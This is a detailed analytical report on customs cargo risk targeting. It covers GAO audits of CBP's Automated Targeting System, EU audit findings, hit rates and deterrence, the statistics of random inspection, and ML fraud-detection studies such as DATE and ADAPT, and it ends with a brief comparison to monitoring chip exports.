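Besides the loss of local knowledge that some US targeting officers feared, automation may lead officers to stop questioning what the system selects. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that people's well-documented tendency to defer to automated results weakens human review as a safeguard. The effect could build up over time, because officers who open only what a model selects see less ordinary cargo and get less practice at noticing what is odd. That would also weaken the rules, many of which come from officers' experience.

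The argument for automation is that machines can handle the volume of data and free officers for harder work. According to CBP's presentation, automation lets the agency move staff to "higher-value activities". On HSDF The Podcast in December 2025, CBP officials described AI that looks for anomalies in the National Targeting Center's data, after which officers decide whether an anomaly is a real concern. Volume is a problem in Lithuania, for example, where an arriving train can have about 60 wagons and analysts have up to 30 minutes to check the X-ray images of all of them, or about 30 seconds a wagon.

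This reply addresses officers' workload but not their deference to the model, since a busy officer has even less time to question a flag. The second phase of the Nigerian pilot plan was designed to test whether officers who saw the predictions found more fraud. A customs service could also reserve some inspections for shipments that officers choose without seeing the model's score. This would keep their skills in use and show whether they were finding violations that the model had ranked low.

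## How accurate has customs targeting been?

The few published figures suggest that customs risk scores perform better than chance, but only slightly better in the best-documented case. In 2011–12, a shipment that the US Automated Targeting System scored as high-risk was less than twice as likely as an average shipment to hold a potential threat. Those figures rest on an indirect definition of a threat, and no newer ones seem to be public. European auditors have mostly examined whether EU countries select the same shipments for control, and have found large differences between countries.

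### The figures from the 2012 audit

CBP calculated the accuracy of its targeting system for summer 2011 to spring 2012, and GAO published the figures in its October 2012 audit. Among examined shipments, the system had scored as high-risk 6.3% of those in which CBP found a potential threat (its true positive rate) and 3.6% of those without one (its false positive rate). The other 93.7% of shipments with a potential threat had scored medium or low, and officers had examined them for some other reason.

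A useless score would flag both groups equally often. Here 6.3 ÷ 3.6 is 1.75, so a high score raised the odds of a threat about 1.75 times. Suppose that one shipment in 1,000 holds a threat. Among a million shipments, the two rates would give these numbers:

| | Scored high | Scored medium or low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a threat | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |
| Holds no threat | 35,964 | 963,036 | 999,000 |
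| **Total** | **36,027** | **963,973** | **1,000,000** |

About 1 in 570 high-scoring shipments holds a threat (63 of 36,027), compared with 1 in 1,000 shipments overall. Officers examining the same number of shipments at random would expect to find 36 threats instead of 63. A medium or low score barely lowers the chance of a threat, since about 1 in 1,030 of those shipments holds one.

A ranking can do much better than the American system. In the Nigerian test of the DATE model, the odds of fraud were more than 500 times higher in the top 1% of the ranking. The comparison is unfair to the American system, partly because of the corrected values in the Nigerian records. DATE also looked for a common fraud that distorts the declaration, whereas someone hiding a weapon can declare the rest of the cargo accurately.

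CBP had set no targets for either rate, so GAO could not tell whether 6.3% was so low, or 3.6% so high, that the rules needed changing.

### Stand-ins for terrorist weapons

The weight set is meant to find terrorist threats, above all weapons of mass destruction. CBP had never found one in a container, so it had no true cases to test the score on. In 2005 it hired a consulting firm to develop a way to measure accuracy. In place of true cases, the firm used "proxy positives", which are shipments with signs of materials or behaviour that it believed resembled a terrorist shipment in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. GAO pointed out that nobody could check whether the resemblance was real.

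A test on proxies such as ordinary smuggling could understate or overstate how well the system would detect a real terrorist plot. Some rules add points when a party to the shipment matches a known or suspected terrorist, and an ordinary smuggler would rarely trigger them. But a group with a single weapon to deliver might also take far more care over its paperwork than a gang that can tolerate losing a load.

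CBP officials acknowledged the problem. After the 2011 update, the agency set up working groups to redefine "national security" and revise its definitions of threats in containers to match. They expected to finish by April 2013.

### Why it matters that only examined shipments count

CBP knows what was in a shipment only if someone examined it. It is supposed to examine nearly all high-scoring shipments and examines few of the others, so high-scoring shipments are over-represented among those examined. In January 2015 GAO reported that fewer than 1% of maritime shipments had scored high in fiscal years 2009 to 2013. So about 1% or less of all innocent shipments must have scored high, compared with 3.6% of the innocent shipments that were examined.

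The true positive rate probably shrinks in the same way. If officers chose their other examinations no better than chance, a high score would still raise the odds of a threat about 1.8 times, but fewer than 2% of all arriving threats would have scored high.

Officers research shipments before choosing which to examine, though, and when they find a threat in one that scored low, the calculation counts it as a miss for the score. If, among shipments without a high score, officers were five times as likely to examine one with a threat as one without, the same data would mean that a high score raised the odds of a threat about nine times. The published figures cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth. Random inspections could, because the choice of shipments would not depend on their contents.

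The previous weight set had a true positive rate of about 20% in 2010, while its replacement generally stayed below 10%. CBP changed its method of calculation in between, and GAO concluded that the rates could not be meaningfully compared. The audit also gives no false positive rate for the older set. If that set had also flagged 20% of innocent shipments, it would have been no better than chance.

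### How CBP chose the 2011 weight set

CBP replaced its weight set in early 2011 to use the data that importers and carriers had begun filing under the "10+2" rule two years earlier. It designed five versions, narrowed the choice to two because they included the new data and up-to-date information about threats from particular countries, and then picked one.

CBP could not give GAO any document showing that the chosen version was more accurate than the other finalist or than the set it replaced. It had compared them with an "impact assessment", which mainly estimated how many shipments each version would score as high-risk. That number matters because a port can examine only so many shipments, but it doesn't measure whether the right ones are flagged. If two versions each flagged 10,000 shipments a month, and one caught 60 threats and the other 30, they would come out equal in the impact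 assessment.

CBP had the means to make the better comparison. The consulting firm had delivered its method in April 2006, including a figure for how much better or worse the system did than random selection. GAO found the method sufficient that August but warned CBP to interpret the results cautiously. CBP's project plan for the new weight set also called for quarterly checks after launch.

CBP did not carry out those checks for 18 months. In summer 2012 it did the calculation once and broke the results down by quarter. Officials said staff had not been consistently available since the firm's contract ended in July 2011. They ran the calculation that summer to prepare for a conference on updating the rules, which they had already decided to hold. CBP had previously revised the rules when new data became available or when it judged that officers had complained enough. GAO thought such feedback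 was too unsystematic to show whether the scores were working.

### Tests with mock shipments

A customs authority that has never caught the kind of shipment it is looking for can invent examples and see how its targeting system scores them. In February 2004 GAO recommended that CBP do this, and suggested covert tests and computer simulations. By August 2006 CBP had done neither. It then built a simulation environment, and by May 2007 it had run about 26,000 mock cargo shipments and modified or updated information in the targeting system. GAO counted the recommendation as implemented.

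Mock shipments are a good way to find faults in the rules. If analysts invent a shipment whose consignee is on a watchlist and the score stays low, they know a rule has failed or carries too few points. They can also repeat the test after each change. GAO does not report what share of the 26,000 mock shipments scored high, and the share would be hard to interpret because it depends on how the analysts imagined a terrorist shipment. Analysts who write both the rules and the mock shipments are likely to leave the same gaps in both. Covert tests, with a dummy load in a real container, would also test the officers and the scanners.

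### What changed after the audit

In 2012, GAO recommended that CBP choose future weight sets based on evidence of their accuracy, and that it set performance targets and check them regularly. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and expected to finish both by September 2013, but CBP did not issue the revised procedures until May 2015. They require managers to compare any proposed weight set with the existing one, and to review a weight set if it misses its target for two quarters in a row. GAO then closed both recommendations as implemented. It did not publish the target or say whether the system had met it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the better procedure has made the scores more accurate.

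Measuring accuracy also requires good records of what officers found, and CBP has long had trouble keeping them. In its March 2004 testimony, *Homeland Security*, GAO doubted whether CBP's data could show that inspectors had examined every high-risk container. CBP introduced a system for recording examination findings in 2008, but the January 2015 audit found that the agency still lacked accurate data on what happened to high-risk shipments. There were about 12 million maritime shipments in fiscal year 2013, so "less than 1 percent" could mean as many as 120,000 cases a year.

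In that audit, GAO also recommended that CBP use standard categories for waiving an examination, choose shipments for its self-inspections by a better method, and calculate its compliance rate differently. The department agreed to these recommendations as well.

### How often examinations find something

The usual measure of targeting is the hit rate, the share of examinations that find a violation, which is close to precision. US public reports include little data on hit rates. According to CSCB, a Canadian association of customs brokers, CBP officers at foreign ports reviewed 10.8 million bills of lading in one year and had 49,415 high-risk shipments examined, 98% of the examinations they requested. These figures don't show how many of the examined shipments held anything illegal.

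The EU publishes more about product safety. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that customs services carried out 387,588 product inspections in 2025. Officers suspended the release of goods in 205,888 of these (53%) and finally rejected them in 58,391 (15%). The 53% hit rate is far higher than any in the American audit, perhaps mainly because unsafe goods are very common. In an EU-wide operation, more than half of the toys and small electronics that officers checked broke EU rules, according to *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* (Pandiello, 2026). Officers picking at random from those goods would have had a hit rate of over 50%. The rate for all imports is probably lower, because the operation concentrated on product types that officials already distrusted.

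Customs can also have a high hit rate and still detect very few unsafe items. It inspected 65 items per million in 2025, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of small parcels had grown so fast. It ultimately rejected only 9.7 items per million. If even 1% of items were unsafe, or 10,000 per million, customs would have stopped about one in 1,000 of them.

### How unevenly EU countries apply the same criteria

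The EU has common criteria for financial risks, such as undervaluation, which are separate from the safety and security checks in ICS2. In 2018 the Commission adopted a binding decision on these criteria to make national customs services select declarations in the same way. The European Court of Auditors' *Customs controls* (2021) assessed whether this had worked, based on visits to five member states and a questionnaire to all 27. The audit shows how differently countries treat the same shipment, but it contains no hit rates because it did not cover the results of the controls.

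In 2019, some countries checked less than 1% of standard import declarations before release and others more than 60%. The visited countries also had different rules for the same suspect goods. Suppose that an importer declares 500 kg of a product from a country whose exporters often understate its value:

| Country visited | What would happen to the 500 kg consignment |
|---|---|
| A and D | The system might select it, depending on the declared price and the importer |
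| B | The system would ignore it, because the rule starts at 1,000 kg |
| C | The system would select it, but officers overrode more than half of such selections |
| E | The system would select it, but officers overrode about a quarter of selections |

Countries write thresholds like the 1,000 kg one into their rules to keep the number of checks within what their staff can manage. The EU decision allows this and sets no limit on how far they can go. Officers could also override the system's recommendations, and the share they overrode ranged from 1.6% in one country to 60% in another. A high override rate might mean that officers were correcting a poor system or that they were short of time. Not all countries required a written reason, so the auditors could not always tell which.

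Simplified declarations let approved importers leave out some details at first. They made up between 25% and 95% of all declarations across the five countries, and two of the countries ran no automated risk analysis on them. In one country, the auditors compared prices in the simplified and standard systems for four types of goods. For two of them, importers using simplified declarations declared systematically lower values per kilogram. For one product, the usual test for undervaluation would have selected about two-thirds of the simplified declarations, but the country never applied it to them.

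Seventeen of the 27 governments told the auditors that the decision would not significantly alter their systems. The five visited countries had mainly matched their existing rules to the new list of criteria. Two of the five used data mining on past cases to write new rules, which the auditors found highly effective at detecting irregularities. Later audits suggest that simplified procedures are still a weak point. In March 2025 the auditors found "serious shortcomings" in import checks in five countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Court of Auditors finds simplified customs rules for VAT collection prone to fraud*.

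The most recent audit concerns exports, which makes it closer to the problem of diverted chips. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), published on 10 November, warns that uneven national enforcement creates opportunities for "forum-shopping", in which exporters send goods through the country with the loosest checks. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026) adds that customs services in the Baltic countries require more documents than others before they let sanctioned goods leave, while those in Italy and Bulgaria require fewer. The Commission had also received about 2,600 anonymous reports of possible violations and passed on only 10% of them to national authorities. These authorities do not have to report what they did with them, so the Commission cannot tell how many of its leads were good. Eight days after the audit, Zeitungsverlag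 Waiblingen's *EU richtet nach Kritik Sanktionsbüro ein* (2026) reported that the EU was setting up a sanctions office in response to the criticism.

Smugglers can choose which country to ship through, and this forum-shopping limits how accurate any one country's targeting can be. A customs service with excellent rules will find few violations if smugglers send their goods through a neighbouring country. Its officers may then wrongly conclude that the rules are failing or that there is little smuggling.

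### Does deterrence make hit rates misleading?

Defenders of targeting can argue that a low hit rate is a sign of success, because smugglers will stop sending suspicious shipments if they expect customs to open them. But the hit rate would be zero whether targeting deterred all smuggling or missed all of it.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, and a simple calculation shows when deterrence should work. Suppose that a smuggler gains *G* if a load gets through and loses *L* if customs finds it. If *p* is the chance of being caught, smuggling stops paying when:

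*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a smuggler stood to gain $1 million when a shipment got through and lose $4 million when it was caught (both figures are invented), smuggling would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeded 20%. American ports scanned about 4% of containers in 2011, too few to deter this smuggler, but a shipment in the high-risk band is almost certain to be examined. Targeting should therefore mainly deter smugglers who can't avoid a high score by making a shipment look ordinary.

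Deterrence could explain why American officers found so few threats, since smugglers who gave up sent nothing. But 93.7% of the threats officers did find had scored medium or low, and deterrence cannot explain that, because those smugglers had not given up. They may have learned which details raised a score and avoided them, or the rules may never have been suited to detecting them.

The penalty matters as much as the chance of being caught, and it varies between countries. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) reports that nine EU countries always treat tobacco smuggling and illegal production as crimes, while others handle smaller cases as administrative offences. Romanian officials worried that criminals would move to countries with lighter penalties. The Next Web's *EU auditors say AI is helping tobacco smugglers pick their next target*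 (2026) reports the lead auditor's view that criminal networks now use AI to work out where to go next. If so, a fall in seizures at one border could mean that smugglers had moved to another, and customs would need information from neighbouring countries to find out. The auditors sampled ten tobacco seizures in each of four countries and found evidence of cooperation with another member state in only 14 of the 40 cases.

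An authority needs an estimate of the smuggling it misses to tell whether it is deterring smugglers or failing to catch them. The EU has no reliable estimate for tobacco. The auditors noted that the anti-fraud office assesses the market mainly from past seizures, which rise both when smuggling grows and when officers work harder. The office lacks access to ICS2 data, which would probably help it target better.

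Trade figures can sometimes show an effect that seizures don't. EU trade in goods with Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025, mostly because companies stopped trading rather than because customs officers stopped their goods, so a hit rate would not capture the drop. But over the same period, EU exports of selected sensitive goods to countries such as Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey rose along with those countries' exports to Russia and Belarus, which suggests that some sellers had only changed their route. The auditors could not determine from the available data how much larger the effect would have been if every country had fully enforced the sanctions.

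## What do random inspections add to targeted ones?

Random inspections let customs estimate what its targeting misses. Customs picks these shipments by chance, with a known probability, regardless of their risk scores. Without random inspections, officers find violations only in the kinds of shipment that their rules already cover. Customs can also use the results to update its rules or models for unfamiliar trade, and the inspections keep smugglers unsure which shipments officers will open. Random inspections catch few smugglers directly, and they lose much of their value if officers can skip them or traders can predict them.

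### How targeting comes to confirm itself

Suppose 105,000 shipments reach a port in a month. The rules flag 5,000, and officers open them all and find 300 violations. The other 100,000 shipments leave unopened. The port's managers can calculate the rules' precision, which is 6%, but not their true positive rate, because the port has no record of how many violations the unopened shipments held. The rules caught 94% of all violations if the unopened shipments held 20, but only 9% if they held 3,000.

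Those records can mislead anyone who uses them to improve the rules. Suppose the rules flag furniture from one region but no frozen fruit, and smugglers use both. After a year, the records contain hundreds of seizures in furniture and none in fruit. An analyst would reasonably add points for furniture and leave fruit alone, and officers would then open more furniture and seize more. Statisticians call this selection bias, because the cases officers chose to inspect differ from the rest. A model trained on inspection results has the same problem.

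The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (2007) notes that US states mostly inspect sites where they expect to find a violation, and that compliance rates based only on these visits are biased. These rates make industry look worse than it is, because inspectors rarely visit clean sites. By contrast, a customs service that judges its targeting rules by its own seizures overrates them, because it has no record of the illegal shipments they missed.

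### Counting the misses

To estimate how many violations its targeting misses, the port has to open some of the 100,000 unflagged shipments at random. If officers open 1,000 of them and find two violations, the rate is 0.2%, so the best estimate is 200 missed violations among the 100,000.

Two is a small number, though, and officers could easily have found one or five by chance. The 95% interval, a range of rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, or from 24 to 720 misses. If the true rate were at the lower end, officers would have had only a 2.5% chance of finding two or more violations. If it were at the upper end, they would have had only a 2.5% chance of finding two or fewer.

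The port can now estimate its true positive rate. The rules caught 300 violations and missed about 200, so they caught 60% of the total. The table shows how much a larger sample would help:

| Random checks | Violations found | Estimated misses (95% interval) | Share of all violations that the rules caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 200 (24 to 720) | 60% (29% to 93%) |
| 10,000 | 20 | 200 (about 120 to 310) | 60% (49% to 71%) |

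Increasing random checks tenfold, to 10,000, would narrow the estimated range of misses to a little over a quarter of its width. But that is twice as many checks as the port makes on flagged shipments, and few managers would agree to it. Managers could instead spread the checks over several months if they were willing to assume that smuggling stayed much the same.

A random sample with no violations doesn't prove that targeting missed none. The share of unflagged shipments with violations could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of random checks. If 1,000 checks found nothing, up to 0.3% of unflagged shipments, or 300 in 100,000, could still contain violations. All these figures also assume that officers recognise every violation in the shipments they open. If they overlook half of the violations in the random sample, the actual number of misses is about twice the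 estimate.

### Cases with unequal chances

Customs can give some shipments a higher chance of random inspection than others. Suppose the port's 100,000 unflagged shipments include 90,000 with low scores and 10,000 with medium scores. Managers expect more violations in the medium group, so they open one in 20 shipments from that group (500) and one in 200 from the low group (450). Officers find four violations in the medium group and one in the low group.

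Five violations in 950 checks is 0.53%, which suggests about 530 misses. That is wrong, because the medium group makes up more than half of the sample but only a tenth of the shipments. To correct it, analysts count each violation as many times as the number of shipments it stands for. If *π* is the chance that customs would pick a particular shipment, the estimate is the sum of 1/*π* over all the violations found:

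estimated misses = 4 × 20 + 1 × 200 = 280

The correction works only if someone recorded each shipment's chance of inspection when officers made the selection. It cannot account for shipments that had no chance of inspection, because no violation found elsewhere can represent them. The estimate also depends heavily on luck. The single violation in the low group accounts for 200 of the 280, so the estimate would have been 80 if officers had opened a different box in that group and found no violation.

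Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, work out how much an item's chance of inspection should rise with its risk in a simplified search. Exactly one item in a group is illegal, inspectors know each item's probability of being that one, and they want to find it in as few inspections as possible. If they can choose the order, they should start with the riskiest. If they can't control the order and keep no record of what they have already checked, as at a checkpoint with a passing crowd, the average number of inspections is the sum of *p*/*q* over all items, where *p* is an item's probability of being the illegal one and *q* is the probability that the next inspection falls on it. This average is lowest when *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*, so an item that is 100 times as risky should get ten times the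 chance of inspection.

Take ten risky items with a 5% probability each and 1,000 ordinary ones with 0.05% each:

| How inspectors choose | Average inspections to find the illegal item |
|---|---|
| Riskiest first, in order | 258 |
| By chance, proportional to the square root of the risk | 605 |
| By chance, proportional to the risk | 1,010 |
| By chance, all equal | 1,010 |

In the example, choosing in direct proportion to risk is no better than ignoring risk, because inspectors keep stopping the same ten items and rarely reach the rest. Customs can list its shipments and track which ones it has opened, so it should not copy the square-root rule. The example still shows that concentrating heavily on high scores can waste inspections when half the danger lies among ordinary cases. It also assumes that the probabilities are right, and random checks are one of the few ways to test that.

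### How US customs came to have a random sample

In February 2004 GAO recommended that CBP run a random sampling programme "that cannot be waived", so that CBP could compare the random results with those of the Automated Targeting System and improve the targeting rules. CBP used its Compliance Measurement Program for this. The programme probably already existed, since the index of GAO's 2001 testimony *Tax Administration* lists a "Customs Cargo Compliance Measurement Program".

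*Cargo Container Inspections* (Stana, 2006), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes CBP's progress after two years. CBP planned to select 30,000 shipments at random in fiscal year 2006 and examine them for compliance with supply chain security. It drew the sample from customs entries, which importers file to declare their goods. Entries describe a container's contents in more detail than the manifest does. GAO reviewed the method and found that it produced a statistically valid random sample.

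However, CBP could not use the sample for its main purpose because it had no system that combined the random and targeted results. Officials could consider whether a single seizure called for a rule change, but they couldn't search inspection results nationwide for patterns. In March 2008 CBP added a database of examination findings, the Cargo Enforcement Reporting and Tracking System, to the targeting system. GAO then counted its recommendation as implemented, four years after making it. CBP could then compare the two kinds of inspection, but it does not seem to have published the comparison. The true and false positive rates in GAO's 2012 audit therefore remain hard to interpret.

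CBP officials also warned against expecting too much from inspection results, arguing that a rule that has never led to a find may still be good if it describes an attack nobody has attempted yet. Random sampling can't settle whether such a rule is good either. If a random sample of 30,000 from 12 million shipments contained no weapons, the upper limit on the share of shipments with weapons would be 3 ÷ 30,000, or one in 10,000, which still allows for 1,200 weapons. Random samples can measure common violations such as false descriptions, but they provide almost no information about a threat as rare as a nuclear device.

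### Monitoring farm pests at the border

The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service uses random inspections to measure a different risk, the pests and diseases that travellers and cargo bring into the country. It developed and tested the method, called Agricultural Quarantine Inspection Monitoring, with the former US Customs Service.

The service organises the monitoring by pathway, a route by which pests can enter, such as air carriers, trucks, cars or ships. Headquarters and field staff list the pathways and the risks on each, and CBP provides figures on arriving passengers and cargo. Federal inspectors then add random inspections to their routine ones, and the department's statisticians review the data. Because the results are separate for each pathway, managers can see whether, for example, trucks carry more risk than ships, and move inspectors accordingly.

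Managers and inspectors resisted random checks at first, as did the staff of the four other programmes that the EPA Office of Inspector General reviewed, which covered workplace safety, wages, trucking and tobacco sales to minors. Understandably, an inspector who could visit a known offender resents spending the day on a business that is probably honest. The agriculture service won over some inspectors by showing that statistics could confirm their "gut feelings" and measure how much their enforcement had improved compliance. Programmes also needed a senior manager who would defend the method.

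The five programmes reported that random checks had uncovered risks they didn't know about and had tested whether their targeting worked. They divided their effort differently, with the workplace safety agency giving 55% of its inspection resources to statistical samples and 45% to complaints and known violations. This evidence comes mostly from interviews with managers of programmes that the reviewers picked because they already used sampling, so it is better evidence that large agencies can use the method than of how much the method achieves.

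### What a random check costs

Random inspections catch much less fraud than targeted ones. In *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) prove that the share of fraud caught by random selection rises linearly with the share of cases inspected, so a customs agency that opens 1% of shipments at random will catch about 1% of the violations. In the Nigerian test of the DATE model, the 1% of declarations that the model ranked highest contained 41% of the fraud.

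That comparison overstates the loss, because a service can make room for a few random checks by dropping the targeted inspections lowest on its list, which are much less likely to find anything. If the port in the example has 5,000 inspections and moves 500 to random checks, it loses the violations in the shipments it ranked 4,501st to 5,000th. Whether the random checks are worth that loss depends on what the port learns from them, and researchers have tested this on real declarations.

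### Simulations on African customs data

In their work on active learning, Kim and colleagues compared inspecting only the imports most likely to be fraudulent with using some inspections for exploration, where cases are chosen for the information they would provide. They used declarations from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Officers in all three had inspected nearly every import, as in the Nigerian test, so the researchers could replay several years of trade under different strategies.

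Each simulation began with a month of full inspection results. The inspection rate then fell by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10% and stayed there. Every week the DATE model chose shipments, the simulation revealed the results for those shipments only, and the researchers retrained the model on all the shipments inspected so far. One version used all its inspections on the highest-ranked shipments. Others used 90% on those and 10% to explore, choosing shipments either at random or because the model was unsure about them.

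The uncertainty method gave each shipment a score of 1 − 1.8 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the predicted probability of fraud. A shipment at 50% scores 1 and a shipment at 0% or 100% scores 0.1, so even shipments with the most extreme predictions keep some chance of being inspected. The method also favoured shipments with more duty at stake, and chose a varied set so that officers would not open many similar ones.

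This table shows the average share of the recoverable duty that each version found over the last 13 weeks, compared with a perfect choice of the same number of shipments:

| Country | Declarations | Fraud rate | Likeliest only | With 10% random | With 10% uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.6% |

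In countries M and N, exploration did no harm and may have helped a little. In country T, the system worked with exploration and failed without it. The more sophisticated exploration method was barely better than the random one, and Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with simple random exploration. Exploration could not replace targeting, though. When they chose every inspection at random, they found between 8% and 11% of the recoverable duty, about what a 10% inspection rate should give.

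In the records from country T, the version without exploration failed because it learned about a small group of companies and kept returning to them. It inspected about 411,000 items in five years, but they came from only 1,392 importers. The mixed version used about 41,000 inspections for exploration, which reached 8,744 importers, and its targeted inspections then covered 7,944. Among the items that only the mixed version's targeting chose, 36.4% were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those that only the other version chose. Officers would have found fraud in 5.8% of the exploratory checks, so the gain came almost entirely from better targeting afterwards.

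One importer in country T had filed 59 declarations since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated officers had inspected none of the 59. In August 2017 an exploratory inspection caught a fraud. The model learned from the result and flagged several of the importer's later frauds, which the version without exploration never did. Kim and colleagues counted 1,652 importers who mixed honest and fraudulent shipments in this way and were inspected in the version with exploration. The version without exploration inspected 74 of them.

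Exploration didn't always help. On an artificial data set covering a single year, the version without it found 30.3% of the recoverable duty, and the mixed versions found about 29%. A year may be too short for old knowledge to become outdated.

### Concept drift and the ADAPT method

Country T's trade changed quickly. Two countries supplied most imports of one group of goods in 2015, but a third had taken over by 2017. This is concept drift, a change over time in how violations look in the data, which makes old rules and models less accurate. Drift can come from new importers, goods or trading partners, as well as from smugglers who change their methods.

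The right amount of exploration should therefore depend on how fast trade is changing, and a customs service can't know that in advance. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, propose a method called ADAPT that adjusts the share every week. It combines two signals:

- **How much trade has changed.** The method represents each declaration as 16 numbers and measures how far the new week's declarations lie from those of the past four weeks. The measure, the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one pile of data into another. ADAPT scales it to between 0 and 1 and treats it as a first guess at the share of exploration, so a drift score of 0.3 suggests about 30%.
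- **What has worked recently.** The method considers 21 possible shares, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. It drops any that are more than 25 points from the drift score, then picks among the rest by chance, and favours those that gave good precision in earlier weeks.

The researchers tested ADAPT on the same three countries and a fourth, C. This table shows the share of recoverable duty found in the last six months, with the best fixed share of exploration chosen in hindsight:

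| Country | Best fixed share of exploration | Likeliest only | Best fixed share | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 28.8% | 37.7% | 36.6% |
| T | 10% | 10.9% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| M | None | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.6% |
| N | None | 77.6% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

ADAPT kept the system from failing in country T and came close to the best fixed share in country C. In countries M and N, where trade changed less, it lost a few percentage points. A manager might accept that loss as insurance, since nobody can know the best share in advance. The gain was clearest for importers new to the system. In country T, ADAPT found 13.2% of the recoverable duty on their goods, compared with 1.1% for the version without exploration.

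Kim and colleagues found that a little exploration helped slightly in countries M and N, whereas Mai and colleagues later found that no exploration worked best. The later study used a simpler model and, for country M, inspected 2% of declarations instead of 10%, so the ideal share seems to depend on the model and the inspection budget as well as on the trade. Neither study could test how smugglers respond, because the importers in the records had faced nearly complete inspection and did not react to the simulated officers. Smugglers who noticed what a model ignored would shift to it, which would probably make exploration more valuable than it was in these studies.

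### Why choosing only the likeliest case can stop learning

Random inspections can be useful even without drift. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) found that insurers who do this can settle on wrong beliefs about fraud even when fraud patterns stay the same.

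In the paper's example, a claim has two characteristics, each between 0 and 1, and each has a weight that determines how much it raises the probability of fraud. Both true weights are 1, but the insurer initially believes they are 2 and 1. The predicted probability is always highest when both characteristics are at their maximum, so the insurer investigates only claims of that kind. From those claims, it can learn the sum of the weights but not each weight separately. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit the results just as well as 1 and 1. After 1,000 investigations in each of 50 simulated runs, the estimates had settled on wrong values.

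The researchers then selected claims at random, giving every claim a chance proportional to its predicted risk. The investigated claims varied more, and the estimates converged on the true weights. A customs service could make the same mistake if it opened only shipments that had both a new importer and an unusual route. It would learn that the combination is risky, but not whether a shipment with a new importer and an ordinary route is worth inspecting.

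Revelas and colleagues demonstrate the failure by example and simulation, and only conjecture a general condition under which a strategy learns correctly. They do prove that if the choice of cases depends only on the data collected so far, an insurer can update its model exactly as if it had chosen the cases at random. A model of this kind does not need the 1/*π* weights that the estimate of misses needs. An officer who picks a shipment because of something that isn't in the data, such as a nervous broker, probably breaks the condition for this result.

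### Keeping smugglers unsure

A smuggler who has worked out the targeting rules can design a shipment to score low and expect it to pass. Random checks remove that certainty, and unlike targeting rules, they do not need to be kept secret. Customs could announce that it opens one in 100 low-scoring shipments, and smugglers still would not know which ones.

A one-in-100 chance of inspection is a weak deterrent by itself. On a simple calculation of gains and losses, smuggling would stop being profitable only for someone who stood to lose at least 99 times as much from being caught as they gained from getting through. That may be true of a trusted company with a licence and a reputation to protect, but not of a shell company that its owner can abandon. Random checks are therefore better at deterring established traders than at deterring professional smugglers.

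Random inspections are also a fallback for when targeting fails. One strategy that Kim and colleagues tested measures the model's recent results before each round and, if they are poor, makes its exploratory checks purely random. They reasoned that a sudden failure might mean importers had reverse-engineered the model, and an importer who has done that can also predict which shipments the model will find uncertain.

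### How random checks go wrong

Some checks that look random are predictable. Where American officers scan every seventh container off a ship, anyone who sees them scan one can count to the next. Containers come off roughly according to their place on the ship, which the carrier knows in advance, so a smuggler with an accomplice at the terminal might be able to arrange a safe position. If a computer instead selected each container independently with a one-in-seven chance, officers would scan about as many containers without following a predictable pattern.

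Waiving a targeted examination loses one chance of a seizure, but waiving a random one does more damage because the sample no longer represents all shipments. Suppose a port draws 1,000 shipments at random, and officers skip 100 of them because they know and trust the importers. They find two violations in the other 900. If the skipped shipments also held two, the true rate in the sample was 0.4%, but the port would report about 0.2%. Officers will tend to skip the traders whom a patient smuggler would imitate or bribe. This is presumably why GAO insisted on a sample that officers could not waive. The Inspector General's audit found records missing for about one in seven high-risk shipments, which shows that such a rule needs checking.

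A random sample also covers only what is on the list it is drawn from. CBP samples from customs entries, so it can't select a container that nobody declared. The agencies in the EPA Office of Inspector General's review often did not know exactly how many businesses they regulated, and they bought commercial databases or asked states for lists before they could sample.

Finally, the people who run the draw can corrupt it. A clerk who sees the selection before it is final could rerun the draw until a friend's container dropped out, and every container on the final list would still look like a random pick. Analysts can test for this by comparing the selections with what chance would produce. If one broker handles 5% of a port's shipments, a fair draw of 1,000 should include about 50 of them, and would very rarely include fewer than 30. A total of 20 would justify an investigation. To make the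 test reliable, the port needs a record of every draw, including cancelled ones, kept by an office that does not run the draw.

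## How far is cargo a good comparison for chips?

Cargo is a good comparison for choosing which cases to check, but a weaker one for what officials can do next. Like customs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few inspectors, relies on data from private firms and faces smugglers who change their methods. But its inspectors have to visit chips in other countries, often after the chips have arrived legally. A chip ranking also has some advantages, since a ping from a chip is harder to fake than a manifest and officials can spend weeks gathering evidence about an alert.

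### Few inspectors and no common method

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, not only chips, and all but 54 took place after shipment. If each of the 218 alerts in the invented example of 10,000 sites needed a visit, the visits would equal about 12% of that total.

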